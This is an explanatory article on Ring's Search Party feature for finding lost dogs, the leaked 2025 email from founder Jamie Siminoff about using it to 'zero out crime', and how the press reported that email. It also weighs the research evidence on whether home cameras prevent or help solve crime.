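# The leaked Ring emails on extending Search Party beyond lost dogs

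## Ring, the Search Party feature and the Super Bowl advertisement

In October 2025, Jamie Siminoff, the founder of Amazon's camera company Ring, told his staff in an email that Search Party, a feature that looks for lost dogs in video from neighborhood cameras, was a foundation for a future in which Ring could "zero out crime in neighborhoods". The news site 404 Media published the email in February 2026 in *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand ‘Search Party’ Surveillance Beyond Dogs*. Ring confirmed that the email was genuine, as heise online reported in *Reduce crime to zero*.

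Ring is best known for its video doorbells, and it also sells outdoor and indoor cameras, lights and alarm systems. Siminoff started the company in his Southern California garage in 2012, and Amazon bought it in 2018 for a reported $1 billion. In March 2023 he was succeeded as chief executive by Elizabeth Hamren, a former Microsoft and Meta executive, and stayed on as chief inventor, according to GeekWire's *Amazon's Ring names Xbox and Oculus vet Elizabeth Hamren as new CEO*. He left Amazon later that year and returned in April 2025, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Ring Founder Jamie Siminoff Returns to Lead Amazon’s Video Doorbell Business* (2025). His new title was vice president of product, and GeekWire listed his responsibilities as Ring, the Blink camera brand, Amazon's in-garage delivery service and its neighborhood wireless network. Most of the press calls him Ring's CEO, though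 Amazon tends to call him chief inventor. He was in charge of Ring when he wrote the email, about six months after his return.

By then Ring was known for privacy and security problems as well as for catching parcel thieves. Hackers had broken into indoor Ring cameras and talked to children through them. In 2023 Amazon paid $5.8 million to settle a case in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused Ring of letting employees and contractors watch customers' videos. Amazon disputed the claims. As 404 Media recounted in *With Ring, American Consumers Built a Surveillance Dragnet*, the company tried to soften its image while Siminoff was away, promoting its cameras as a way to film funny moments on the porch. There was also a short-lived television show, *Ring Nation*.

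Ring runs Neighbors, a free app for local posts whose feed also appears in the main Ring app. People use it to warn each other and, very often, to look for pets. Ring counted more than a million posts about lost or found pets in a single year, and Search Party grew out of the lost pet posts. Police can request video on Neighbors through a separate tool called Community Requests.

### How a search works

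The owner of a missing dog writes a lost dog post in the Ring app and adds a photo, and the app then offers to start a Search Party. Ring's software uses the photo and the details in the post to determine what to look for. In *The Ring Super Bowl Ad*, Siminoff told the technology journalist David Pogue, who writes as pogueman, that the software considers the dog's breed, size, fur pattern and markings, along with when and where it escaped. The software then searches video from outdoor Ring cameras near the owner's home for a similar dog.

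If Search Party finds a possible match, the camera's owner gets an alert showing the photo of the missing dog next to the clip from their camera. The dog's owner isn't notified yet. The camera's owner can share the clip, call or message the dog's owner, or ignore the alert. According to Ring's *ICYMI* (2025), a shared clip appears as a comment under the original lost pet post, not as a private message, and neighbors in the area can see those posts. The search stops automatically after a few hours unless the dog's owner confirms that the dog is still missing.

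Every Ring doorbell and outdoor camera can take part in Search Party. Indoor cameras cannot, and two models that work in either place, the Stick Up Cam and the Outdoor Cam, qualify only if the owner has set them up as outdoor cameras. Ring's answers to common questions add that the owner must pay for a subscription that stores recordings, because the software searches saved video. Since February 2026, anyone in the United States with a free account has been able to start a search at no charge, even without a Ring camera.

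Ring limits each Search Party search to the area around the pet owner's home and restricts the access of people it catches misusing the feature. The company says Search Party does not use AI to identify pet owners or other people. In September 2026, *Ring's new feature helps neighbours share local alerts and safety updates* (Wilmot, 2026) reported that Search Party would reach Britain in October, along with the Neighbors app.

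Search Party is on by default. As Ring stresses, camera owners choose whether to share footage, but the search itself is automatic. When a new report comes in, the feature scans video from available cameras nearby "without asking your permission each time", as the product-testing organization Consumer Reports put it. Owners who have never opened the settings have consented only by not turning it off. Krishnamoorthi (2026), a Democratic congressman who wrote to Siminoff after the leak, called this "passive consent". Neighbors and passersby who appear in the video have no setting to change.

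According to Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*, the account owner can turn the feature off by opening the menu in the Ring app, tapping Control Center, then Search Party, and disabling "Search for Lost Pets". A pet icon beside that setting turns it off for individual cameras. A second switch on the same screen controls Fire Watch, which looks for wildfires. People who share access to a camera receive the alerts and can pass on clips, but they cannot change these settings. Krishnamoorthi complained that opting out takes six steps, while Engadget's *Here's how to disable Ring's creepy Search Party feature* called it "fairly easy to do". The steps are easy enough, but owners have to know about the feature before they can turn it off.

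### The launch date and the number of dogs

Amazon announced Search Party together with Ring's first 4K cameras. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat who has questioned Ring about its practices for years, dates the announcement to September 30, 2025. Amazon said the feature would start rolling out in November, first for dogs and later for cats and other pets. Reports disagree about when Search Party began. Siminoff told Pogue that the company had announced it in September, while 404 Media wrote that Ring launched it in October. The October date probably comes from publicity before the planned rollout, such as an October 10 post on Ring's blog that described the feature in the present tense.

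Siminoff wrote the email in early October, days after Search Party was announced and before it was due on any customer's camera. He therefore had no examples yet of dogs it had helped reunite with their owners.

By February, Ring was advertising that Search Party had found "more than a dog a day" since launch. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, put the number on X at 99 dogs in 90 days, as PetaPixel reported in *People Are Freaked Out by the Ring Doorbell Camera Super Bowl Ad* (2026). Pogue puts the figure at over 100 customers in the first 90 days. These figures are roughly consistent. Ninety-nine dogs in 90 days is 1.1 a day, and 90 days before the Super Bowl was November 10, which is consistent with a November launch.

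When Ring and Jassy gave the numbers of dogs found by Search Party, neither explained which dogs were counted or how. Ring asks owners to update their posts when a dog comes home and to email the company their stories, so the count may be based on what owners report. If so, it would miss dogs whose owners never got back to Ring, and it could include dogs that came home because somebody read the post, with no help from the AI.

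The cases Ring chose to publicize suggest that the second possibility is real. Ring's *How Search Party for Dogs Is Reuniting Pets with Their Owners* (2026) describes three of them, and none mentions an AI alert. A neighbor got in touch after seeing Lainey, a husky and shepherd mix in Arizona. Another neighbor commented that they had seen Truffle, a Labrador, and phoned when he turned up again in the same area. In the case of Nyx, a husky in Kansas, a neighbor wrote that somebody had appeared on their Ring camera with a dog like him. An alert may have prompted that comment, or the neighbor may simply have remembered. When Amazon opened the feature to people without Ring cameras, it credited Search Party with the Nyx video. It also quoted Chris, a camera owner in Florida, whose account is the clearest evidence of the AI working as intended. He received an alert that he might have spotted a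 missing dog, and he pointed out that nobody checks their cameras every time something runs past.

Engadget compared the 99 reunited dogs with the roughly ten million pets that go missing in America each year and calculated a success rate of about 0.005 percent. This seems too harsh, since most of those animals never had a Search Party looking for them. Ring's million posts a year are a better basis for comparison. That is about 250,000 posts in 90 days, or one reunion for every 2,500 posts. Even this understates the feature's success rate, because the million includes found animals and pets other than dogs. The best comparison would be with the number of searches people started, but neither Ring nor Amazon gave that figure alongside the reunions.

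### The advertisement

Ring advertised Search Party during Super Bowl LX on February 8, 2026. The 30-second advertisement cost $8 million, according to Pogue. Siminoff narrates the story of a family that has lost its dog, Milo, played by Siminoff's own dog. He explains that one post of a photo "starts outdoor cameras looking for a match", and a box labeled "Milo Match" closes around the dog on screen.

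The part people remembered starts fifteen seconds in, when a graphic of the neighborhood shows its cameras switching on and blue light spreading from house after house. TWiT's *How Amazon Ring's Search Party AI Raises New Questions* described homes joined by blue "surveillance cones". The graphic reminded Pogue of Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The headline of Daily Dot's *Skynet* (2026) the next day suggests that people on social media made the same comparison.

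Jassy called the feature a "compelling" use of AI. Most of the replies to his post disagreed. Several outlets reprinted a joke in which the government asks how to get Americans to accept constant surveillance and Ring answers with puppies. Some owners filmed themselves smashing their cameras.

The objection behind the jokes was that if software can pick one dog out of a neighborhood's recordings, Ring or somebody with power over Ring could have it pick out a person. 404 Media wrote that it was easy to imagine the feature being used against suspected criminals, undocumented immigrants or anyone the neighbors found suspicious. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, saw the advertisement as a preview of biometric identification (recognition by bodily features) in ordinary home cameras; its full response is *No One, Including Our Furry Friends, Will Be Safer* (2026). Markey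 said publicly that the feature had more to do with mass surveillance than with dogs. The magazine *Inc.*, which Pogue quotes, judged that going from dogs to people would take no great technical advance.

Siminoff gave a round of interviews the following week. He told Pogue that the reaction was "definitely an overreaction" by people who did not necessarily know how the feature worked, and he repeatedly stressed that customers own their cameras and decide what to send. This accurately describes the sharing but does little to address worries about the searching, because the software searches the recordings before the owner makes that decision, and Ring chooses what it looks for. Siminoff did concede that, given another chance, he would have replaced the graphic with a scene of a customer getting an alert and choosing whether to respond.

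He was also puzzled that nobody had minded earlier. Ring had sent customers several emails about Search Party in the autumn, he said, "And—nothing." That slightly overstates the lack of reaction, since *New Ring cameras get Search Party feature that can find lost dogs*, in T3, reported at the time that many users were annoyed to find the feature enabled by default. Those complaints were about a setting, but the Super Bowl advertisement showed the feature to millions of people who did not own a Ring camera and might live across the street from one. Pogue attributes much of the alarm to ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, whose agents were by then using facial recognition to track people, and to Ring's planned partnership with Flock Safety, which sells license plate readers to police. Ring dropped that plan four days after the game.

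The leak came six days later, after people had spent a week and a half arguing about what Search Party might become. It made public an email that Ring's founder, Siminoff, had sent to his staff, which Krishnamoorthi quoted in a February 26 letter to him.

### From the launch to the leak

The last two dates below are the ones Krishnamoorthi gives in his footnotes.

- September 30, 2025: Amazon announces Search Party for dogs.
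- Early October 2025: Siminoff emails Ring's staff about the feature's future.
- November 2025: Search Party is due to start reaching customers' cameras.
- February 2, 2026: Ring previews its Super Bowl campaign and reports more than one reunited dog a day. The same month it lets people without Ring cameras start searches.
- February 8, 2026: The advertisement airs.
- February 10, 2026: The Electronic Frontier Foundation publishes its objection.
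- February 12, 2026: News breaks that Ring has canceled the Flock Safety partnership.
- February 18, 2026: 404 Media publishes Siminoff's email.

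## The October 2025 email and how it was reported

Siminoff sent the email to every Ring employee. Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, obtained it after the uproar over the Super Bowl advertisement and wrote the site's February 18 story. He later read the main passage aloud in *Ring Is Just Getting Started* (2026), an episode of the site's podcast. He thought Siminoff had sent the email in the first couple of days of October, right after Ring presented Search Party.

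Ring confirmed to the technology site The Verge that the email was genuine, Tuohy reported in *Ring's AI-powered Search Party won't stop at finding lost dogs* (2026). The company also didn't contest the leak when Koebler asked for comment, and told him that Siminoff doesn't email that many people anything he wouldn't say in public.

The email went to the whole company but took four months to leak, which is a little odd. Joseph Cox, who edited the story, was surprised by the delay and supposed that the leak had needed a catalyst. Emanuel Maiberg, another of the site's founders, guessed that Ring's staff saw nothing in the email to leak because they already assumed the technology would be used on people. A simpler version of Maiberg's guess is that the email didn't sound like a secret, since Siminoff was telling interviewers that same month that AI and cameras could nearly end neighborhood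 crime.

### The wording

The passage that most outlets printed is five sentences and about a hundred words long. The Daily Beast's *Leaked Email Shows Dystopian Plan for Ring ‘Search Party’ Feature* and Biometric Update's *Ring expands ‘Search Party’ function from lost dogs to broader surveillance* print identical versions of it. Tuohy's version differs only in using "innovative" instead of "innovation".

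Siminoff began by telling staff that Ring had never launched so much innovation, and that the quality was as impressive as the quantity. He wrote that "the foundation we created with Search Party, first for finding dogs," would become one of the most important technologies for achieving Ring's mission. Staff could "now see a future where we are able to zero out crime" in neighborhoods, he wrote. There were "so many things to do to get there", but for the first time Ring had the chance to "fully complete what we started".

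The phrase "first for finding dogs" attracted the most attention. It implied later uses, which Siminoff didn't name. He was explaining how the technology would serve Ring's mission of fighting crime, which suggests uses beyond finding pets. Taken alone, though, the phrase could refer only to cats and other pets, which Amazon had already said would come next.

While editing the story, Cox raised another possibility, that the next step Siminoff had in mind might have been Fire Watch or Familiar Faces, both of which Ring released between the email and the leak. Familiar Faces uses facial recognition to name visitors a camera owner has tagged. Koebler replied that Siminoff was explicitly talking about crime and that neither feature was really for fighting it. This is convincing for Fire Watch but less so for Familiar Faces, since it is fairly ordinary to want a security camera to tell a relative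 from a stranger at the door.

It is unclear what Siminoff meant by "foundation." He wrote that Ring would build on what it had created, not that Search Party itself would look for anything else. He may have meant the software that picks out a particular animal. Koebler stressed on the podcast that this software is supposed to recognize your dog and not merely a dog, which he considered essentially like facial recognition. Siminoff could also have meant the network of cameras that a single post can set searching, or the alerts that let owners decide what to share. Ring would need different software to recognize people, but it could use the alerts for a crime without any new recognition software, by asking owners near the scene to check their recordings.

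The meaning of "mission" is easier to infer. Siminoff doesn't define it in the passage, but Engadget's *Ring could be planning to expand Search Party feature beyond dogs* (2026) quotes him as saying, when Amazon bought the company in 2018, that "our mission to reduce crime in neighborhoods" had been at the core of everything Ring did. The same history probably explains "what we started". By Koebler's account, Ring rose to prominence as a crime-fighting company with police partners, then almost stopped talking about crime while Siminoff was away. Koebler therefore took the end of the passage to mean that Siminoff was back and intended to resume the old mission. The Independent's *Leaked email shows Ring CEO using Charlie Kirk’s assassination to justify expansion* called the significance of the phrase unknown, which seems too cautious. Cox found the sentence "ominous", though he also said this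 was speculation he would never put in an article.

Siminoff told his staff they could "see" a future in which crime is zeroed out, but he gave no date for it. He wrote that "we", meaning Ring, would be able to do this, and didn't say that Search Party would do it alone. Tuohy tied the claim to Search Party by introducing the quotation with the words "with Search Party". She had some reason to, because his previous sentence was about Search Party. But he had opened by praising everything Ring had just launched, and "now" could refer to all of it.

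The goal can't be literal, since, as Koebler observed, cameras on houses won't end tax fraud, domestic violence or murders among people who know each other. He thought the real targets were crimes that annoy homeowners, such as package and car theft. Maiberg, who used to own a Ring camera, doubted that cameras would help even with those. He had a serious package theft problem and found that a video of the thief was no use unless the police acted on it, so he took the camera down and had his packages sent somewhere else.

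Siminoff wrote of "so many things to do to get there", acknowledging that Ring was a long way from this future and implying that he wanted to reach it. He didn't list any of those things.

In the five sentences, Siminoff doesn't name a product other than Search Party, set a date or a budget, announce a decision to search for people, or mention faces or the police. The other published lines from the email are just as general. According to Engadget, he signed off by saying he couldn't wait to show everyone "all the exciting things we are building over the years to come". The Independent quotes him as excited "to be back to Day 1" and ready to use everything available, "especially AI". This second line may not be from the October email. The Independent attributes a remark about the killing of the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk first to the same message and then to another, so it isn't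 reliable on which email contained what.

### The case that Ring had a plan

TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'* sets out the critics' argument most clearly. Siminoff wrote that Search Party was for dogs first, so critics infer that Ring would later use it, or something built on it, for another purpose. Since that purpose was to eliminate crime, and dogs don't commit crimes, they conclude that Ring must intend to look for people. Tuohy makes much the same point about wildfires and asks what exactly Ring would use to eliminate crime.

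The circumstances of the email strengthen this argument. Siminoff ran Ring and had the authority to have such a thing built, and he was telling the whole company what its work was for. He also wrote before the backlash, when he had no particular reason to choose his words defensively. Koebler and Cox thought this also explained why Ring started with dogs, since it would have wanted to introduce the technology with a use that nobody could object to. In February, Ring asked who could be against finding dogs.

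The last step is the weakest, because although crime involves people, a tool against crime does not have to search for them. Ring could build one that looks for a stolen car or bicycle, which would suit the package and car thefts that Koebler considers the realistic targets. It could also use its cameras to warn owners about unusual activity, which is closer to how Siminoff described the technology in public. This is only partly reassuring, because a search for a stolen car is in practice a search for its driver. Still, the passage alone does not show whether Ring would next look for faces, license plates or nothing in particular.

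Readers guessed at what the passage left out. Koebler expected Ring to begin with terrible, high-profile cases, such as a child abduction or the aftermath of a terrorist attack, because surveillance companies tend to introduce new tools that way. Cox could imagine Ring checking passersby against the sex offender registry. He was thinking of Citizen, a neighborhood alert app that had charged users for warnings about registered offenders living nearby. Engadget suggested that Ring might combine Search Party's many cameras with Familiar Faces to find specific people. These worries are sensible, but Siminoff mentions none of them in the passage. He told Pogue in the week of the leak that Ring was "not at all actively working" on a search for missing people.

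### The case that Siminoff was encouraging his staff

Engadget called the words about crime "particularly troubling" but cautioned that this was "just an email" and didn't necessarily indicate a company plan. Much of the passage supports that caution. Siminoff had recently returned to Ring and had just presented a large batch of products. He praised his staff in superlatives, linked their work to the mission he had founded the company on and told them that they had a historic opportunity. Founders tend to exaggerate when they write this sort of message after a launch, which would also explain why the goal is impossible and why the steps toward it are missing. Ring similarly said that Siminoff was speaking broadly about long-term potential.

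However, the missing details are only weak evidence that Ring had no project to search for people. Few executives put budgets or schedules in a congratulatory email to the entire staff. We would expect Siminoff to write roughly the same passage whether he had already assigned engineers to such a project or had only a vague ambition, so we can't tell from the passage whether the project existed.

Siminoff could have encouraged his staff by thanking them for reuniting families with their pets. Instead, he told them that finding dogs was the first use of a technology that mattered because of crime. Employees who hear this from the head of the company learn which ideas he is likely to approve. Even allowing for the email's superlatives, he believed that the technology behind Search Party would help Ring fight crime, and he wanted his staff to believe it too.

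The email is good evidence of a plan if "plan" means a direction the founder wanted the company to take. It only makes it more plausible that the company had assigned somebody to build a way to find people with Search Party.

### The headlines

404 Media used a careful verb, "suggests", in its headline. Cox said on the podcast that the words "first for finding dogs" made the editors comfortable with it. The subheading, "indicating a plan to expand", was a bit stronger. In the story, 404 Media wrote that according to the email, Search Party or features like it "would be expanded" to zero out crime. The phrase "would be expanded" is Koebler's paraphrase. Siminoff wrote that a foundation would become important and that staff could see a future, and Koebler combined the two into a statement about what Ring would do.

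The paraphrase was repeated more widely than the wording it summarized. Krishnamoorthi used it in his letter to Siminoff, placing "would be expanded" between two genuine quotations, which makes it easy to mistake for something Siminoff told his employees. The technology forum Slashdot wrote in its summary of the 404 Media story that Search Party "was never intended to stop at pets". Koebler went beyond his own headline on the podcast, where he called the expansion "the stated plan". A few minutes earlier, Cox had said that they didn't know what Search Party might become.

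Tuohy predicted in her headline ("won't stop at finding lost dogs") what 404 Media had only suggested. In one sense the prediction was already true, since by her account Ring had recently extended Search Party to wildfires. Her article is more careful than its headline. She reports that Ring has "bigger plans" for its neighborhood search, prints the passage in full and ends by asking how Ring means to reach its goal. Like 404 Media, Salon used "suggest" in the headline of *Complete what we started* (2026), but it then wrote that the company "had no intention of stopping with dogs and cats". Siminoff's email supports this as a description of his own ambitions, but it doesn't show what the company had decided.

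The Biometric Update headline is misleading in a different way. The present-tense "expands" suggests that Ring had changed the product, but the article describes no such change. The article first mentions "ambitious plans" and later says the company saw "potential uses far beyond tracking animals", which is roughly accurate. The Daily Beast also weakened its claim between headline and story, from a "dystopian plan" to a "vision" and then to "potential".

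The biggest overstatement came from the Apple news site 9to5Mac, in *Leaked email proves Ring intended to use surveillance feature for people*. The article calls this "a firm plan" and cites the quoted passage as proof, but the passage doesn't mention people or describe a firm plan. The article is right that Ring had admitted the email was genuine, but this establishes only who wrote it, not what he intended to build.

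Android Authority ran two stories on February 19 that could leave readers with very different impressions. *Leaked email suggests Ring’s camera network could drift into Big Brother territory* (2026) described zero crime as the camera network's "ultimate goal, according to Siminoff". *Ring pushes back after 'zero out crime' email sparks privacy fears* (2026), published after Ring responded, reassured readers that the company "almost certainly" had no plans for mass surveillance any time soon, and added that it would be unlikely to announce them if it did. The email supports this reassurance no better than it supports the claim that Ring had a firm plan.

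Many readers had made up their minds before they saw the email. 404 Media had warned after the Super Bowl that Ring could turn Search Party on people, and Koebler acknowledged that the idea wasn't original. When the email appeared, heise online quoted the warning and wrote that the email seemed to confirm exactly that. But Siminoff had written only about crime, and the references to undocumented immigrants and suspicious-looking strangers came from 404 Media's earlier article. Engadget reproduced a post in which the Libertarian Party of Maricopa County, Arizona, took the email as evidence that Ring's partnership with Flock Safety had been a mass surveillance scheme "from the start", though Siminoff doesn't mention Flock in the passage.

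Koebler had a good defense of publishing what everybody already suspected. He argued that journalists should distinguish between assuming that something is happening and having a document that shows it. His document showed that Ring's founder connected Search Party with ending crime, and a headline saying just that would have been alarming enough. Records of what Ring's engineers were working on would show whether anyone was actually building a search for people. Krishnamoorthi requested similar records in a letter that gave Ring until March 12, 2026 to hand over documents and communications about the use or potential of Search Party and other doorbell features "to identify individuals".

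## Siminoff's public claim that cameras and AI could nearly end neighborhood crime

Siminoff used the email's most quoted phrase in public in October 2025, the same month he sent the email. While promoting *Ding Dong*, his book about Ring, he told Tuohy of The Verge that in "most normal, average neighborhoods" the right amount of technology, together with AI, could "get very close to zero out crime". He thought this was 12 to 24 months away, "maybe even within a year". *The Verge Delivers a Bad Article About Amazon's Ring*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, reprints the passage and criticizes The Verge for putting such an implausible claim in a headline.

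Siminoff conceded that nobody would ever stop all crime. His forecast is hard to check because he didn't say what an average neighborhood was, or how close to zero would count as very close. The 12 months ended in October 2026, and the 24 months end in October 2027.

He defended the claim in November on The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, whose host published the transcript as *Ring's Jamie Siminoff thinks AI can reduce crime* (Patel, 2025). Siminoff said he wanted to "asterisk" the claim. He had meant neighborhoods with all of Ring's products, and he said it was "always crazy to say something like zero out crime", though it made a good goal. This is a noticeable retreat from his earlier forecast, which included a date. But he still saw a way to reach almost no crime in a neighborhood, and he credited AI with making it possible. Before AI, he said, reducing crime had been "a forever mission".

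Anyone who followed these interviews therefore knew in 2025 that Ring's founder hoped to nearly eliminate neighborhood crime with cameras and AI. The leaked email added an explicit link between that goal and Search Party. Siminoff had come close to making the link on *Decoder*, where he answered questions about crime by talking about lost dogs and called the dog search "a good way to look at" how cameras could work together. But he presented Search Party there as an example of neighbors cooperating, while in the email he called it a foundation for the crime mission and finding dogs its first use. The email was otherwise vaguer than the interviews, in which he tried to explain how AI would reduce crime.

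### The neighborhood guard

Patel asked for that explanation. Siminoff told him to imagine a neighborhood with unlimited resources, where every house had security guards who had worked there for ten or twenty years. They would know the family, how it lived and who came and went. Private security for the whole neighborhood would know everything too. If a dog got lost, the guards would call each other and one of them would soon find it. Siminoff wanted to use AI to give Ring's cameras this sort of knowledge.

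The first change would be to the alerts. Alerts for every movement are of little use to someone with eight cameras, because no one can review them all. Siminoff wanted the software to alert owners only to what they should look at. He called this "anomaly detection", meaning that the software would detect anything out of the ordinary.

A good alert would then bring a person to the scene, or at least seem to. Siminoff said burglars used to knock on doors at three in the afternoon to find an empty house, and the first Ring doorbells made this riskier by letting owners answer from anywhere. AI would extend this awareness to the area around the house, so somebody might come outside to look, or a light might switch on. Yard signs would help by warning offenders to expect a recording. He thought many small measures like these would together make neighborhood crime no longer "profitable", and the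 people committing it would "move into another job".

Siminoff stressed that people would make the decisions. Each house would be its own "node", and its owner could ignore any alert. He was relaxed about the software making mistakes because owners could check for themselves. If it reported a deer in the living room, the owner would look and find no deer. A false alert about a person outside is more serious, because a worried owner might go out and confront someone who has done nothing wrong.

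Patel asked whether a neighborhood with all-knowing guards at every house "might suck". Siminoff accepted the challenge as fair, but he assumed Patel lived somewhere safe and offered to take him to places where people have to lock themselves in when they get home from school. Patel still had doubts three months later, saying in The Verge's *Let’s talk about Ring, lost dogs, and the surveillance state* (2026) that it wasn't entirely clear how Ring would eliminate crime through AI alone.

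### Where the cameras would need to recognize people

Much of what Siminoff described doesn't require identifying people. Software can detect somebody at a back window at three in the morning, turn on a light and wake the owner.

But the guard in Siminoff's analogy is useful largely because he knows who belongs. To treat a stranger as unusual and a relative as normal, the software has to tell them apart, which Familiar Faces does with facial recognition. Siminoff himself complained that it was silly to get an alert when his wife came home.

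Recognition matters even more once cameras start alerting each other. If a camera records a man trying car doors, sending a general warning to the next street wouldn't require any recognition, and people already post such warnings on Neighbors. But to spot the same man, the cameras on that street would need re-identification, which means recognizing one individual in video from different cameras by face, clothing, build or gait. Search Party does something similar for dogs. Giving the police the man's name would take a further step, such as comparing his face with a database.

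Patel asked Siminoff where he would draw the line on connecting cameras to other stores of data, particularly facial recognition. Siminoff replied that Ring had a responsibility to build safe products and that Familiar Faces was "not connected". He compared it to searching for a name in the photos on an iPhone. Patel then described a camera that identifies a would-be car thief by face and tells the police, and asked if Siminoff was willing to go that far. Siminoff said he didn't think "you have to go as far as that real time stuff", because anomaly detection and greater awareness would be enough. He added that "certainly it's not what we're building".

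Siminoff denied that Ring was building such a system at the time and said he thought it wouldn't need one, but he didn't promise that Ring would never build it. His opinion depends on his expectation that better alerts and deterrence can nearly eliminate crime without identifying anyone, which has little support in the research.

### Whether home cameras prevent crime

Ring's best-known evidence comes from Wilshire Park, a Los Angeles neighborhood where it began installing about 40 free doorbells in May 2015. Siminoff had hoped to cover 80 to 90 percent of homes but reached 10 percent. In March 2016 Ring announced that burglaries had fallen by 55 percent in six months compared with the surrounding neighborhoods, though it later gave the period as seven months. The Los Angeles police separately analyzed the ten months from July 2015 and found 21 percent fewer burglaries than a year earlier.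 They adjusted this to 42 percent because burglaries had risen nearby.

MIT Technology Review's *Video doorbell firm Ring says its devices slash crime* (2018) could not find the improvement in public crime data. Burglaries in the three police districts containing the doorbells had gone up over both periods, and Wilshire Park had more burglaries in 2017 than in any of the previous seven years. Ring wouldn't share its data or say which areas it had used for comparison, so nobody could check its figure directly. The homeowners' association in neighboring Country Club Park also told the magazine that Ring had run a parallel test there with 200 devices but never reported the results.

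Maria Cuellar, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the magazine that the Wilshire Park sample was too small. She added that people who volunteer for a doorbell may differ from their neighbors, for instance by being more afraid of crime and already taking other precautions. A rough calculation supports her point about size. If 40 doorbells covered a tenth of the homes, there were about 400 homes. Consumers' Checkbook puts the chance of a break-in at about one in 50 American homes a year, which would mean eight burglaries a year among 400 homes, or about five in seven months. A 55 percent drop would then be two or three fewer burglaries, which could easily happen by chance.

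Ring tried again in Newark, New Jersey, in 2018, donating more than 500 doorbells and cameras to homes in two neighborhoods. It reported that burglaries there fell by more than half from April through July, compared with the same months of 2017. But burglaries also fell by as much as 65 percent in parts of the city outside the trial.

West Valley City, Utah, ran the only one of these tests that was independent of Ring. From September 2017 to August 2018, it gave doorbells to about a tenth of the households in an area of 764 homes and compared the area with 754 homes next door. Burglaries fell by 41 percent in the area with the doorbells and by 50 percent in the area without them. Total property crime fell by 25 and 32 percent, respectively. The difference doesn't show that doorbells increase crime, because the areas were again small and adjacent, and Ring had offered discounts to residents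 of both, so some homes in the comparison group may have had doorbells too. Still, this trial had the clearest design of the tests, and its failure to show a benefit is awkward for Ring.

Five years after these trials, researchers interviewed for Undark's *Do Video Doorbells Really Help to Deter Crime?* (2023) said there was still very little published data. The article relies on work by Dan Calacci and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, who compared how often people in Los Angeles posted on Neighbors with police crime figures for 2019 and found no significant correlation. This is good evidence that the Neighbors feed is a poor guide to the amount of crime, but it is only weak evidence on whether burglars avoid houses with cameras.

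Evidence on how offenders respond to cameras is mixed. Ben Stickle, a criminologist who studies package theft, and his team watched 67 YouTube videos of porch thefts and found that most thieves were unfazed by the camera, but thieves who noticed a camera and walked on would rarely appear in such videos. *Do Security Cameras Deter Crime?* describes a television station's survey of 86 imprisoned burglars. Most said they would leave if they saw cameras or set off an alarm, while a few took such equipment as a sign of valuables. Chelsea Binns, a professor at John Jay College of Criminal Justice, considers deterrence the main purpose of a home camera. She told WBUR, in *Ring says police partnerships help solve crimes*, that burglars had once hit every house on her block except hers, which had cameras and signs. Even if her cameras protected her house, the rest of the block was still burgled.

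Research on closed-circuit television (CCTV) is better, though it mostly covers public places. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 40 years of it. An earlier report of the results, summarized in SecurityWorldMarket's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018), pooled 76 studies and found an average crime reduction of 13 percent, which is worthwhile but far from nearly ending crime. The effect was largest in car parks, but crime also fell significantly in residential areas.

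The best argument for Siminoff's idea comes from the same review, which found that actively monitored cameras reduced crime more than cameras that only recorded. Most home cameras only record until the owner checks them, and AI could watch all of them continuously for less than any security company would have to pay people to do it. We don't know whether this would have the same effect, because the operator of a public camera system can often send somebody to the scene, whereas a Ring alert may reach an owner who is at work.

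*Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a more favorable result in Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019. Cities with more crime may install more cameras, so instead of simply comparing cities, the study used the presence of local camera manufacturers to predict how many cameras each city installed. Crime fell significantly more steeply where camera networks were denser, especially crime visible in public. Large camera networks can probably deter crime, but a Chinese city's surveillance system is very different from doorbell cameras whose owners can ignore an alert.

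Britain has tried something closer to the neighborhood Siminoff describes. The Home Office's *Evaluation of the Safer Streets Fund Round 1, year ending March 2021* (2023) covers a £25 million program against burglary and theft in 52 areas. The measures included extra CCTV and street lighting, new locks, alarms and video doorbells, according to the UK government's *Safer Streets Fund is building confidence in the police*. Professional Security reported that residents worried less about being robbed, but that the evaluators found minimal evidence of an immediate effect on burglary and similar crime. These results don't rule out a later benefit, because they were preliminary and the work took place during the pandemic.

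A shortage of cameras can hardly still be the main obstacle to nearly ending neighborhood crime. PetaPixel's *39% of Americans Now Have a Video Doorbell at Home* (2026) reports a Reviews.org survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 39 percent had a video doorbell and about a third had an outdoor smart camera. The doorbell figure is almost four times the share of homes that Ring once said was enough to halve burglaries. Siminoff's claim therefore depends on AI making a very large difference, and none of these studies tested the AI he described.

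### Whether they help solve it

At least for CCTV, the evidence that cameras help solve crimes is stronger than the evidence that they prevent crimes. Matt Ashby, a British criminologist, found that CCTV was associated with a substantial increase in the chance of solving most types of offense, according to Police Professional's *CCTV is a ‘powerful investigative tool’ to solve crimes, study finds*. An Australian study, *Does CCTV help police solve crime?*, matched similar cases on the rail network in New South Wales. Police solved 24.8 percent of cases when they requested footage and 21.0 percent when they didn't. The gains were larger for theft and property damage than for assault.

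Piza, Connealy and colleagues (2025) found no such benefit for shootings in Chicago. *The relative and joint effects of gunshot detection technology and video surveillance* compared shootings covered by cameras, gunshot sensors or both with a group weighted to resemble them, and found that neither technology made police more likely to solve a case. Police solved more nonfatal shootings where they had support centers that combine the output of several technologies. The researchers hadn't set out to test the centers, but the result suggests that how police use video may matter more than whether they have it.

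Evidence of what home cameras achieve is patchy, partly because police rarely track the results. Farivar (2020), in *Cute videos, but little evidence*, asked 40 American police agencies that had partnered with Ring what the footage had achieved. Thirteen had made no arrests from it, 13 could confirm some, two gave estimates, and the rest didn't know. None had data linking a fall in property crime to Ring. Houston estimated more than 100 arrests in a little over a year, in a city with about 16,000 burglaries a year.

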